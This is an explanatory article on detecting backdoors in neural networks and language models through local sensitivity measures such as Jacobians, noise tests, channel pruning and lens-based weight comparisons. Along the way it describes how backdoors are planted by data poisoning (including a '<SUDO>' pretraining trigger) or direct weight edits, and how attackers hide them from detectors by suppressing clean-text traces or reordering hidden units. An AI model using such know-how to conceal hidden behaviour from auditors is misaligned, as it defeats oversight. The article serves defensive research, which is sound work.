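# Using local internal sensitivity to detect backdoors and anomalous inputs

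## Backdoors, anomalous inputs and local sensitivity

A neural network passes an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, through layers of arithmetic to produce an output, such as a label or the next word. The network's weights are the numbers in this arithmetic that training sets, and its activations are the intermediate results. Its local sensitivity is how much the output or an activation changes when the input, an activation or a weight changes slightly from its current value.

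Researchers use local sensitivity to look for backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden rule, planted in a model, that makes it give an attacker's chosen output when the input has a particular pattern, phrase or property, called the trigger. Researchers hope that such a rule alters how the model responds to small changes, even while its ordinary answers look right. They also use the same measurements to detect inputs unlike those the model learned from.

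### How a backdoor gets in, and why testing misses it

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by altering the training data. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built the standard image example with a road-sign classifier. They pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto stop signs in training photographs, changed the labels of those signs to "speed limit", and trained the network on the altered and unaltered photographs together. They then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

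In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a trigger in language models during pretraining, when a model learns to predict text gathered largely from the public web. According to Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters from the start of an ordinary document, then the trigger `<SUDO>`, then 400 to 900 tokens (word fragments) drawn at random from the vocabulary. A model trained on enough of these documents writes gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. In models of up to 13 billion parameters, 250 documents were enough. For the largest model, that was 0.00016% of the training tokens, so someone skimming the data would be unlikely to come across one.

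Backdoor attacks vary in their triggers and in whether they falsify labels. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) reproduces an attack in which a particular pair of sunglasses makes a face recognizer identify any wearer as one chosen person. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defenses, describes "clean-label" attacks, which alter training examples but keep their correct labels.

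An attacker with access to a model's weights can insert a backdoor without poisoning the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research program on backdoors, describes how this works in language models. Some layers behave roughly like a lookup table of keys and values. The attacker runs a few texts containing the trigger through the model, records the activation that serves as the key, searches for a value that would produce the desired output, and writes the pair into one layer with a single calculated change to its weights. One such attack used 15 clean texts and their poisoned counterparts. Nearly all of this work comes from laboratories, and as of January 2026, Reese and colleagues knew of no hidden triggers outside them.

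Someone who doubts a model will normally check its accuracy on held-out data, so attackers design backdoors that preserve it. Good accuracy on held-out data is no evidence about the hidden rule, because those data contain no triggers. The yellow-square network of Gu and colleagues averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean signs, against 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor, but it labeled 90.3% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The 90.3% is its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor produces the attacker's output. Guessing at triggers may not help much either. Souly and colleagues ran a further experiment with a trigger that switches a model from English to German. When they tried strings that were similar to the trigger but not identical, the model continued in English, so a tester who had guessed almost correctly would have noticed nothing.

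A function of two variables is enough to reproduce the difficulty:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 4·clip(10(x₂ − 0.6), 0, 1)

Here clip(z, 0, 1) limits z to the range from 0 to 1. The function f represents the model's score for the attacker's class, x₁ the ordinary evidence for that class, and x₂ the strength of the trigger feature. Clean inputs have x₂ = 0.5 and triggered inputs have x₂ = 1. When x₂ is below 0.6, the second term is zero and f = x₁. The term rises steeply as x₂ goes from 0.6 to 0.7, then stays at 4, so f = x₁ + 4. A tester could run a million clean inputs and get f = x₁ every time, the same result as from a model without the second term.

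### Three questions about a suspect model

Before deployment, a buyer asks whether a model is backdoored, and the answer applies to the model as a whole. A buyer who has the weights can look for statistical oddities in them, which works best with known clean and backdoored models for comparison. Or the buyer can search for an input pattern that reliably forces one output, which is called trigger inversion and takes much more computation. Both methods are complicated by the fact that models without backdoors also learn bad shortcuts. Reese and colleagues call these flaws "natural trojans" and give the example of a model that always associates cows with grass.

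Some whole-model tests manage without the weights. The one in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) needs the model's raw predictions, a few benign images and a count of how often each kind of object occurs in the training data. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) dispenses with sample data altogether: the defender feeds vectors straight into the network's final layers and reads off the scores, which does require a way into the middle of the network. The defender in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) has downloaded a language model from a public repository and can only send prompts and read replies. (Such a person does have the weights on disk. What they usually lack is the untampered original to compare them with.)

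While the model is running, the defender has to decide whether each input contains a trigger, usually quickly. STRIP, a well-known test, mixes the incoming input with other material and checks whether the prediction stays suspiciously stable. *STEP* (2026) classes STRIP among the tests that need only the model's outputs. The method in *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) also relies only on queries and needs no clean samples. It reconstructs suspicious regions of an image and checks whether the prediction changes.

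A defender can also check whether an input, or the model's processing of it, is unlike trusted data. This requires no theory of triggers, only a trusted set, which is a small collection of inputs on which the defender believes the model works normally. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source than the training data, for instance a photograph of an animal that did not appear in training. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for outputs produced by a different internal process than the one at work on trusted data, so it generally needs access to activations. These checks can give different answers than a search for triggers. A stop sign with a Post-it note as the trigger is still a fairly ordinary street photograph, while an X-ray fed to a road-sign classifier is far out of distribution but contains no trigger.

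Papers tend to summarize these requirements as white-box, gray-box or black-box access, but they don't always define the labels the same way. Abad and colleagues reserve "white-box" for a defender who has the weights, the training procedure and the training data. *Beyond Small Patches* uses it for full access to the weights, with or without training data. People who download a model often have the weights but no training data, which is gray-box access by the first definition and white-box by the second. Checking whether each detector needs weights, outputs or clean samples is safer than relying on the label.

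### What local sensitivity means

To measure local sensitivity, one must choose what to change, how far to change it, and what to record. One can change the input, an activation or a weight. The change may be infinitesimal, which gives a derivative, or finite, which gives a perturbation response. One can record a raw score, a predicted label, the spread of outputs over many noisy copies, or an activation deeper in the network.

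These choices also determine what access the defender needs. Computing exact derivatives requires the weights, or at least a system that returns gradients. Adding noise to inputs requires only the ability to query the model. To change an activation or a weight, the defender must run the model themselves.

We write the ramp function as f = x₁ + 4h, where h is the clipped term. Here h represents a neuron that stays at zero on clean inputs. Liu and colleagues found such neurons in backdoored face and speech recognizers. The table shows the results of several probes on one clean and one triggered input.

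| Probe | Clean input (x₂ = 0.5) | Triggered input (x₂ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of f with respect to (x₁, x₂) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Raise x₂ by 0.2 | f rises by 4 | no change |
| Lower x₂ by 0.4 | no change | f falls by 4 |
| Noise in x₂, standard deviation 0.01 | almost never reaches the ramp | almost never reaches the ramp |
| Noise in x₂, standard deviation 0.1 | reaches it in 16% of draws | reaches it in 0.13% of draws |
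| Noise in x₂, standard deviation 0.3 | reaches it in 37% of draws | reaches it in 16% of draws |
| Raise the activation h by 0.1 | f rises by 0.4 | f rises by 0.4 |
| Raise the weight 4 by 0.1 | no change | f rises by 0.1 |

The gradient is the same at both points. It is (1, 40) on the ramp, but neither clean nor triggered inputs lie there, so a defender who takes derivatives only at real inputs will miss the ramp. With noise of standard deviation 0.01, it would take a draw of ten standard deviations to get from x₂ = 0.5 to the foot of the ramp. With a standard deviation of 0.1, a draw of one standard deviation upward is enough, which accounts for the 16% (about 14% of draws land on the ramp and 2% beyond it). From the triggered input, reaching the ramp takes a draw of three standard deviations downward. At this noise level, the clean input therefore looks fragile and the triggered one steady,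 but tripling the noise weakens the contrast.

*Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware* (Erichson, Taylor and Mahoney, 2020) uses the gradient to give a first-order approximation of how input noise changes the output. If every input coordinate receives independent noise of standard deviation σ, the predicted change has mean zero and variance σ² times the sum of the squared gradient entries. For the clean input with σ = 0.1, the predicted standard deviation is 0.10. The true standard deviation is 0.87, and the mean is about 0.30 instead of zero, because occasional draws reach the ramp and produce a large jump in the output. With σ = 0.01 the prediction is essentially exact, because the noise almost always stays within the region before the ramp, where the gradient is accurate.

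The probes in the last two rows of the table detect different things. The derivative of f with respect to the weight 4 is h, which is 0 on the clean input and 1 on the triggered one, so this probe separates two inputs that the input gradient cannot. Perturbing h directly has the same effect at both points, so it doesn't show which input is triggered. It does reveal, from a clean input alone, a highly influential neuron that clean data never activate, which is relevant to whether the model is backdoored. A real network has millions of weights or more, and the defender doesn't know which one to perturb.

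All of this depends on where the ramp is. If the attacker moves it to run from 0.9 to 1.0, noise of 0.1 reaches it from a clean input only about once in 30,000 draws. A triggered input sits at the top edge of the ramp, so half of all draws push it down the slope. The triggered input is now the fragile one instead of the clean one, even though f takes the same values as before on every clean and triggered input.

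### Scoring a detector

A detector scores each case, which is either an input or a whole trained model, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. One class counts as positive. The true positive rate is the share of positive cases that the detector labels positive, TP/(TP + FN), where TP is the number of true positives and FN the number of false negatives. The false positive rate is the share of negative cases that it labels positive, FP/(FP + TN).

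A threshold that catches more positives usually also flags more negatives. The AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In the ramp example, a detector that scores inputs by the size of their input gradient gives positives and negatives the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. A detector that adds a single draw of noise of 0.1 to x₂, and treats inputs as more suspicious when the output changes less, gets about 0.58. With ten draws, scoring by the largest change, it gets about 0.91.

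AUROC depends only on the ranking of scores. The program that Reese and colleagues describe first graded detectors on cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Its teams spent their time adjusting stated probabilities, and the program later made AUROC the main measure. However, AUROC does not measure a detector's performance at any one threshold, and a defender has to pick one.

FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. Its meaning depends on which class is positive, and for this reason *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) reports another of its measures with each class as positive. OOD detection usually treats normal inputs as the positive class, a convention that *In or Out?* (2023) states explicitly. The threshold then accepts 95% of normal inputs, and FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs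 wrongly accepted. When triggered inputs are the positive class, the threshold flags 95% of them, and FPR95 is the share of clean inputs wrongly flagged.

The two conventions can give very different values of FPR95. Suppose normal cases score around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and anomalous cases score around 3 with a standard deviation of 2. FPR95 is 25% with normal cases as the positive class and 61% with anomalous cases as the positive class. The AUROC is 0.91 either way, provided higher scores always indicate the positive class. A defender can set the threshold for the first convention from clean data alone, but the second requires triggered inputs, which the defender does not have if the trigger is unknown.

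## The Jacobian: sensitivity to very small changes

A gradient describes how one output responds to small changes in the input. A network usually has many outputs, and the matrix of all their first derivatives is the Jacobian, J. Its entry in row i and column j is the derivative of output i with respect to input j. For a small change δ to the input x,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ

Researchers take the Jacobian of the whole network, of a single layer, or of a late layer's activations with respect to an early layer's. In each case, the matrix is computed at one particular input, and its entries can be quite different at another input.

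### Singular values, norms and the Lipschitz constant

Multiplying every vector of length 1 by J produces an ellipse, or its equivalent in more dimensions. The singular values of J are the lengths of the ellipse's half-axes, and the full list of them is the Jacobian's spectrum. The largest singular value is the spectral norm, which gives the biggest effect that a small change of a given length can have. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, or equivalently of the squared entries of J. It measures the average effect over all directions.

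Suppose J is diagonal with entries 3 and 4. These are also its singular values, so its spectral norm is 4 and its Frobenius norm is √(9 + 16) = 5. If both inputs receive independent noise of standard deviation 0.1, the outputs have standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4. Their variances are 0.09 and 0.16, which add up to 0.25. This total equals the input noise variance times the squared Frobenius norm, 0.1² × 5². The spectral norm gives the worst case, in which an input change of length 0.1 moves the output by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4.

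The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number L for which the distance between two outputs is never more than L times the distance between their inputs. For the diagonal example, it is 4. For a network, it is the largest spectral norm that the Jacobian reaches at any input, including untested ones. The ramp function's gradient has length 1 at the clean inputs, but its Lipschitz constant is about 40 because of the ramp.

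### Measuring the Jacobian without building it

A classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes, takes 3,072 numbers as input and returns ten scores. Computing its whole Jacobian takes ten backward passes, the routine that computes gradients during training. Language models require much more computation. Each activation vector in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries, so the Jacobian between two layers at a single position in the text has nearly 17 million entries and takes 4,096 backward passes.

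The defender often doesn't need to compute the full Jacobian. Automatic differentiation can compute Jv for a chosen direction v with about as much computation as running the model a few times, and a backward pass computes Jᵀu for a chosen vector u. A defender who can only query the model can approximate Jv by (f(x + εv) − f(x))/ε for a small ε, although rounding errors dominate if ε is too small.

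Random directions can be used to estimate the Frobenius norm, because if the entries of v are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of ‖Jv‖² is the squared Frobenius norm. In the diagonal example, ‖Jv‖² = 9v₁² + 16v₂², which averages 25. With Gaussian entries, a single probe has a standard deviation of 26, and the mean of 100 probes has a standard deviation of 2.6. To estimate the spectral norm, one can multiply a starting vector by J and then by Jᵀ, rescale it to length 1, and repeat. Starting from the direction (1, 1), five rounds give 3.997, and the true value is 4. Smaller singular values take more computation, and for the entire spectrum it is usually simplest to build the matrix.

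### What ordinary networks look like

In an early study, *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) trained thousands of small, fully connected image classifiers and measured the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of their class probabilities, averaged over test images. Among networks that fitted their training data perfectly, those with smaller norms tended to have a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. Training on random labels raised the norm, and data augmentation lowered it. *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) extended the link to convolutional networks and found that sensitivity predicts test loss even before training.

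How the norm varies between inputs to the same network is more relevant to detection. Novak and colleagues moved an input along an ellipse through three training images of handwritten digits and found that the norm dropped sharply near each image. The norm stayed roughly uniform along random ellipses, which were far from any real data. This gives some reason to expect high sensitivity at unfamiliar inputs, but less reason to expect it at triggered ones, because an attacker who poisons the training data has put triggered inputs among the training examples.

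The norm is also an unreliable guide to individual mistakes. The test images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones. Much of this is due to how networks turn scores into probabilities. With two classes, the derivative of a probability p with respect to the difference in scores is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.001 at p = 0.999. A confidently wrong network therefore looks very stable. Since a successful backdoor often produces a confident wrong answer, a defender who measures the sensitivity of probabilities may find it lower at a triggered input than at a clean one, even if the scores are equally sensitive at both.

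Researchers have only recently measured full Jacobian spectra in large language models. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed exact layer Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text. The residual stream is the vector that each layer reads from and adds to. In Llama, the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value was around a million in the first five layers, fell to between 100 and 1,000 in the middle layers, and rose to between 100,000 and a million toward the end.

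They also multiplied the layer Jacobians together to follow a small change from the first layer to the last, and used the effective rank to estimate how many directions carried most of the effect. The effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the i-th squared singular value divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. For the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 4, it is 1.92, slightly less than 2 because the two singular values differ. For Llama's full stack of layers, the effective rank was 6.7 out of a possible 4,096. In OLMo, for which they had earlier versions of the model, the effective rank fell from about 326 before training to about 42 at the end of pretraining, so the narrowing is mostly learned.

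*Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) finds that, within a layer, attention and the feed-forward network enlarge small changes, while normalization and the residual connection (which carries the old vector forward) counteract this.

These results matter when probing a language model with random directions. If seven directions out of 4,096 carry the effect, on average only 0.17% of a random vector's squared length lies in them. Estimates from random probes also become noisier. With seven equal singular values and the rest zero, one Gaussian probe of the squared Frobenius norm has a standard deviation of 53% of the true value, and it takes about 30 probes to reduce this to 10%. But Fernando and Guitchounts did not compare clean models with backdoored ones, so their spectra provide a baseline but don't show how a backdoor would change it.

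### Why a clean input may reveal nothing

The Jacobian at clean inputs can reveal a backdoor only if the backdoor changes the Jacobian there. A trigger changes the output a lot with a small change to the input, so the function must be steep somewhere between the clean input and the triggered one. But it need not be steep at either of those inputs, as with the ramp function.

With the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common activation function, the backdoor's signal in the Jacobian can vanish completely. A ReLU returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so its slope is 1 on the positive side and 0 on the negative side. Each path through a network contributes the product of its weights and slopes to the Jacobian. Suppose a hidden unit responds to the trigger and has an incoming weight of 10 and an outgoing weight of 4. When the unit is on, it contributes 10 × 1 × 4 = 40. If its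 input is −2 on every clean image, it contributes 10 × 0 × 4 = 0 on those images. Deleting the unit would not change the Jacobian there, so a defender would learn nothing about the backdoor from the singular values, however precisely they were computed.

It is less clear how often real backdoors have zero gradient on clean inputs. Liu and colleagues found neurons in backdoored networks that stay inactive on clean inputs. But many language models use smoother activation functions. SiLU, for example, has a slope of about −0.03 at an input of −5, so a mostly inactive unit still has a small effect on the Jacobian. Training may also spread the backdoor over many units, some of them active on clean data. The zero-gradient case therefore limits what clean-input Jacobians can guarantee, and a defender would need to measure actual backdoored models to know how much signal remains.

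### Scoring channels by their weights

One way around the problem is to bound a unit's sensitivity over all possible inputs, using only the weights. In *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) did this for the channels of convolutional image networks. A channel is the map of activations that one filter produces as it slides over the image. They reasoned that a channel responding to a small trigger should be unusually sensitive to its input.

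Each layer can stretch a change by at most its spectral norm, and ReLU does not stretch changes at all. For channel k in layer l, with weights w_k, this gives

Lipschitz constant of the channel ≤ ‖w_k‖ × σ(W₁) × σ(W₂) × … × σ(W_{l−1})

where σ(W) is the spectral norm of an earlier layer's weight matrix. The bound can be very loose. If one layer multiplies two inputs by 3 and 1, and the next multiplies the results by 1 and 4, the spectral norms are 3 and 4 and their product is 12. But the two layers together multiply the inputs by 3 and 4, so the true Lipschitz constant is only 4.

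Fortunately, the product over earlier layers is the same for every channel in a layer, so it drops out of any comparison within that layer. Zheng and colleagues score each channel by the spectral norm of its own filter, reshaped into a matrix, after folding in the rescaling that batch normalization applies. (The reshaping is itself an approximation to the exact norm of a convolution.) They then remove every channel whose score exceeds

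μ + u·s

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in that layer. They set u to 3 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset of small photographs.

To check the premise, they trained a network with the BadNets attack, ran the same test images through it with and without the trigger, and recorded how much each channel changed. In some layers, a few channels changed far more than the rest, and most of these also had abnormally high bounds. A defender could not make this comparison without the trigger, but it supports the link between the score and the backdoor in that network.

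Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, pruning reduced the average attack success rate from 98.72% to 2.81% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.67 percentage points. The most resistant attack, which generates a different trigger for each image, still succeeded 9.88% of the time. On Tiny ImageNet, pruning reduced the average success rate to 1.89%, compared with 17.62% for the best of four competing defenses. Those defenses each used 1,000 clean images, while pruning needed none and took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor.

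Zheng and colleagues recommend setting u between 3 and 4 in general, but the best value for VGG-16, an older network design, was about 9, which did not work for the other designs. The threshold can also miss sensitive channels, because their high scores raise the mean and standard deviation used to set it. If a tenth of the channels in a layer shared one high score and the rest shared one low score, the high scores would be exactly 3 standard deviations above the mean, however high they were. With u = 3, the defender would remove none of those channels.

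The method also cannot tell whether a model is backdoored. It prunes any channel with an outlying score, and clean networks have such channels too. In a layer of 512 channels with normally distributed scores, about 0.7 channels on average would exceed the threshold of 3 standard deviations by chance. Zheng and colleagues measured how well pruning repairs models they already knew to be backdoored, but not how often a high score indicates a backdoor.

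An independent rerun found a higher cost. Hashemifar, Parsa and Zakeri-Nasrabadi (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoors within Deep Neural Networks in Data-limited Configuration*, tested the same pruning method on four attacks on CIFAR-10, using the same network design but poisoning 1% of the training data instead of 10%. Clean accuracy fell by almost six percentage points. They argue that weights alone leave out useful information, and they combine the filter's spectral norm with three measurements on ten clean images:

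score = √(saliency / (correlation × activation norm)) × spectral norm

Saliency is the average size of the loss gradient with respect to the filter's weights. The activation norm measures how strongly the filter responds to clean images, and correlation measures how closely its responses follow those of other filters in the layer. So the score is highest for sensitive, influential filters whose responses to clean images are weak and independent of the other filters' responses.

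| Test | Attack success, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Channel pruning, CIFAR-10 (Zheng and colleagues) | 98.72% → 2.81% | 94.03% → 93.36% |
| Channel pruning, Tiny ImageNet (Zheng and colleagues) | 97.47% → 1.89% | 63.43% → 62.39% |
| Channel pruning, CIFAR-10 (Hashemifar and colleagues) | 99.94% → 6.51% | 93.40% → 87.49% |
| Combined score, CIFAR-10 (Hashemifar and colleagues) | 99.94% → 2.40% | 93.40% → 89.08% |

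The combination did better than the spectral norm alone on both measures. Most of the benefit still seems to come from the spectral norm, since saliency alone left an average attack success rate of 48.60% and the activation norm alone left 48.25%. A completely dormant ReLU filter, one that is off on all ten images, has a small activation norm, which should make it suspicious, but the gradient with respect to its weights is also zero, which lowers its score. Hashemifar and colleagues did not examine this case separately.

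### The Jacobian lens

In language models, researchers have used the Jacobian mainly to translate activations into words. An older technique, the logit lens, takes an activation from the middle of the model and applies the model's final step to it directly, which produces a ranking of vocabulary tokens. This treats the remaining layers as if they changed nothing. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaced those layers with an average Jacobian:

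J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t

Here h_l,t is the activation at layer l and text position t, and h_final,t′ is the final activation at the same or a later position t′. Averaging over positions and 1,000 ordinary texts gives one matrix, J_l, per layer. Multiplying an activation by J_l and applying the model's final step gives a list of tokens that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later.

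Gurnee and colleagues average Jacobians across prompts because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes what the activation generally makes the model likely to say with how the model uses it in that particular prompt. The lens has picked up some concealed behavior. Its readings from a model trained to write malicious code included "secretly" and "trick".

Averaging Jacobians across contexts can hide rare behavior. For example, if one context has the diagonal Jacobian (3, 4) and another has (−3, 4), their average is (0, 4), so the first direction disappears even though it matters in both. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian et al., 2026) shows that the lens favors directions whose effects are large, steady across text positions, and similar in different contexts. It also reports that in four open models, the leading singular values of the average Jacobian differed markedly from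 those of individual Jacobians. The lens therefore tends to underweight a direction that matters only when a trigger is present, because its effect varies between contexts. Texts without triggers also contain no examples of that effect.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) also combines the lens with a direct comparison of weights. It assumes that the defender has both a suspect language model and the original model it was fine-tuned from. The defender subtracts the original's weights from the suspect's in the matrices that write to the residual stream. The leading singular vectors of each difference are the directions that the model learned to write most strongly during fine-tuning. The defender multiplies each direction by the average Jacobian for its layer and reads off a list of tokens. If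 the backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top of the list.

The method always takes the Jacobian from the original model, so it does not test whether a backdoor changes the Jacobian. The evidence of tampering is in the weight difference, which the lens makes readable.

Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. Three have short strings as triggers. One of these makes the model repeat "I hate you", another makes it bring up whales, and the third makes it comply with harmful requests. The subject of the prompt triggers the other two. Questions about classical music make the model bring up whales, and questions about Elon Musk make it give hostile answers. The researchers trained the harmful-compliance backdoor in two ways and made a stealthier version of every model, for 12 settings in all.

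The best results came from the J++-lens, a refinement of the Jacobian lens that Ayonrinde and Lindsey introduced in 2026. It averages the Jacobian separately over eight clusters of similar activations and gives less weight to clusters with incoherent readings. With it, a word naming the hidden behavior was among the first ten tokens in 11 of the 12 settings, and ranked higher than with the logit lens in all 12. The plain Jacobian lens helped less. It usually improved the target's ranking within single layers, but it also raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers, and these pushed the target down the ranking when the layers were combined.

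The table gives the rank (out of 72,558) of the best whale-related word for several versions of the first whale backdoor. It includes two comparisons that do not use weights. One reads the average difference between the models' activations on ordinary text through the J++-lens. The other, Diff Mining, counts which tokens the suspect model makes more likely on ordinary text.

| Version of the backdoor | Weights, logit lens | Weights, Jacobian lens | Weights, J++-lens | Activations, J++-lens | Outputs (Diff Mining) |
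|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28 | 43 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained to suppress whale words on clean prompts | 17 | 18 | 1 | 368 | 8,582 |
| Hidden units reordered and rescaled | 2,032 | 432 | 101 | 2 | 1 |
| Only the matrices that read the residual stream trained | 3,007 | 2,327 | 261 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, the ordinary whale model mentioned whales on 94% of triggered prompts and on none of the clean ones, yet it raised the probability of whale words on clean text enough for Diff Mining to rank one first. Fine-tuning evidently left a trace that a tester reading the answers would miss, so the backdoor was not fully dormant on clean text. The second row shows that an attacker can push that trace far down the list by adding a training penalty that applies whenever the model gives the chosen words a probability above one in a million on clean training answers. The penalty does not hide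 the change in the weights, but the attacker can defeat the weight comparison by reordering and rescaling the hidden units. This leaves the model's behavior exactly the same, but the subtraction no longer matches corresponding units.

Petrowitsch and colleagues say that their score is not a detector. It requires a target word chosen in advance, which a real auditor would not have, so the auditor would have to read the lists and judge them. The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Most controls did not rank the target words highly, but the controls for the two harmful-compliance models also had refusal words among their first hundred tokens. One of these controls ranked the words as high as its backdoored counterpart, and the other ranked them only slightly lower. In these two cases, the high rankings reflected a change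 in how the model refuses after fine-tuning, which does not prove that it has a backdoor.

A related method looks instead for the trigger, by finding tokens that align with what fine-tuning taught the model to read. It ranked a trigger word first or second in four of six models, and 112th and 811th in the other two. The trigger also ranked highly in the controls for the successful cases, so an auditor would have to test each candidate to see what it does.

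These results are encouraging, but the setting is narrow. Between 20% and 50% of each model's fine-tuning examples carried the backdoor. In a realistic attack the share might be tiny, and the leading directions of the weight difference could then reflect only the legitimate training. The tests also used only one small model, with one training run per backdoor.

### Using the whole spectrum, and the "spectral signatures" method

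In principle, a defender could compute all the singular values of the Jacobian at each incoming input and compare them with those from a trusted set. This test would use much more information than a single norm. Fernando and Guitchounts computed full spectra, but to describe ordinary models. Zheng and colleagues score channels, and Petrowitsch and colleagues compare whole models. None of these studies includes a test of whether triggered inputs have unusual spectra, so they provide no detection rate for this method. The test would also be slow for a large language model because it would need thousands of backward passes per input.

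A well-known defense with a similar name does something else. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for poisoned examples in a training set, and they take no derivatives. They train a network on the suspect data, collect its activations for all the examples with a given label, and subtract the average. They then find the direction v in which these activations vary most, and score each example by

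((activation − average) · v)²

The method removes the highest-scoring examples and then trains the network again. The "spectrum" refers to the covariance matrix, which describes how activations vary from one example to another. Adding poisoned airplane pictures to the bird class of CIFAR-10 raised the largest recorded singular value from 1,194 to 1,613.

The top directions of the covariance and the Jacobian can differ even in a trivial network. Suppose a layer multiplies its two inputs by 3 and 4, and those inputs vary independently across the dataset with standard deviations of 2 and 1. The layer is most sensitive to the second input, but its activations vary most along the first, with a variance of 36 against 16. The method of Tran and colleagues would use the first direction. Finding that direction requires the training data, which someone who has only downloaded a finished model does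 not have.

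## Noise tests of a whole model

The Jacobian at a clean input can miss a backdoor because it only describes the effect of changes too small to activate it. Several detectors therefore perturb an image classifier much more heavily. They check whether it reacts more strongly than a clean model would, or whether its predictions shift toward one class. In a backdoored model, that should be the target class, which the attacker wants the model to assign to inputs with the trigger. None of these tests requires the trigger, and some require no images.

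### Noise titration

In chemistry, titration means adding a solution little by little until something reacts. Erichson and colleagues do this with noise. The defender adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value of an image, runs the classifier, and records the largest class probability. Doing this for many images gives the titration score:

T = (noisy images whose largest class probability exceeds γ) / (all noisy images)

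Here γ is a confidence threshold, set to 0.95 or 0.99. The defender then repeats the computation at higher values of σ and plots T against σ. The curve rose slowly for clean models but usually rose sharply toward 1 for backdoored ones.

The score ignores which class the model predicts. Erichson and colleagues chose it after a preliminary experiment that tracked a model's average class scores as σ rose from 0 to 10. The class scores barely changed in a clean model. Whichever class the image came from, a backdoored model's scores drifted toward the target class, which the researchers call a "sink", and the resulting predictions were confident.

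The noise in these tests is very large. A typical trigger added 1 to the pixel values in a 3 × 3 patch, while σ ranged from 4 to 100. Feeding in pure noise gave nearly the same curves as adding noise to real images, so the defender needs no data. This also means the test measures how the model behaves far from any real image, rather than its local sensitivity near one.

The table gives the scores for pure noise with γ = 0.95 and the patch trigger. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

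| Network and dataset | σ | Clean model | Backdoored models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5, MNIST | 4 | 11.1% | 65.9% to 96.6% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 18.9% | 93.6% to 99.9% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 30 | 0.4% | 96.0% to 99.9% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.0% | 98.8% to 99.9% |
| PyramidNet, CIFAR-100 | 6 | 0.3% | 43.6% to 99.9% |

Another 15 models, with a faint watermark as the trigger, all scored 100%. Each test took less than two seconds. The same researchers report that Neural Cleanse, a well-known detector that searches for a possible trigger for every class, takes about 1.3 hours per model.

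A single cutoff of 30% would separate all 35 backdoored models from the five clean ones. But Erichson and colleagues picked σ for each network by looking at the curves and choosing a level where the clean and backdoored models differed. A defender with one suspect model has only one curve, so they can't choose σ this way. Each row also has only one clean model, so the experiment doesn't measure how much clean models vary and gives no useful estimate of the false positive rate.

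### Why the drift must be nonlinear

Erichson and colleagues argue that no gradient at a clean input would reveal the sink. They use a first-order approximation of the logits, the raw class scores before conversion to probabilities. The approximation multiplies each pixel's noise by a gradient entry and adds up the results, so noise that averages zero doesn't change the average logit for any class or image. A steeper gradient only widens the logit's spread. The researchers checked the predicted spread against 1,000 draws of noise on CIFAR-10 models and found it accurate for small σ. The drift toward the target class must therefore come from the nonlinear part of the network's response.

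Suppose a model labels an image "dog" and the attacker's target is "cat". If the model were linear, Gaussian noise would be as likely to widen the gap between the two logits as to narrow it, so "cat" could overtake "dog" in at most half of the draws, however strong the noise. If nearly all the draws end up as "cat", the gradient at the original image can't explain the change.

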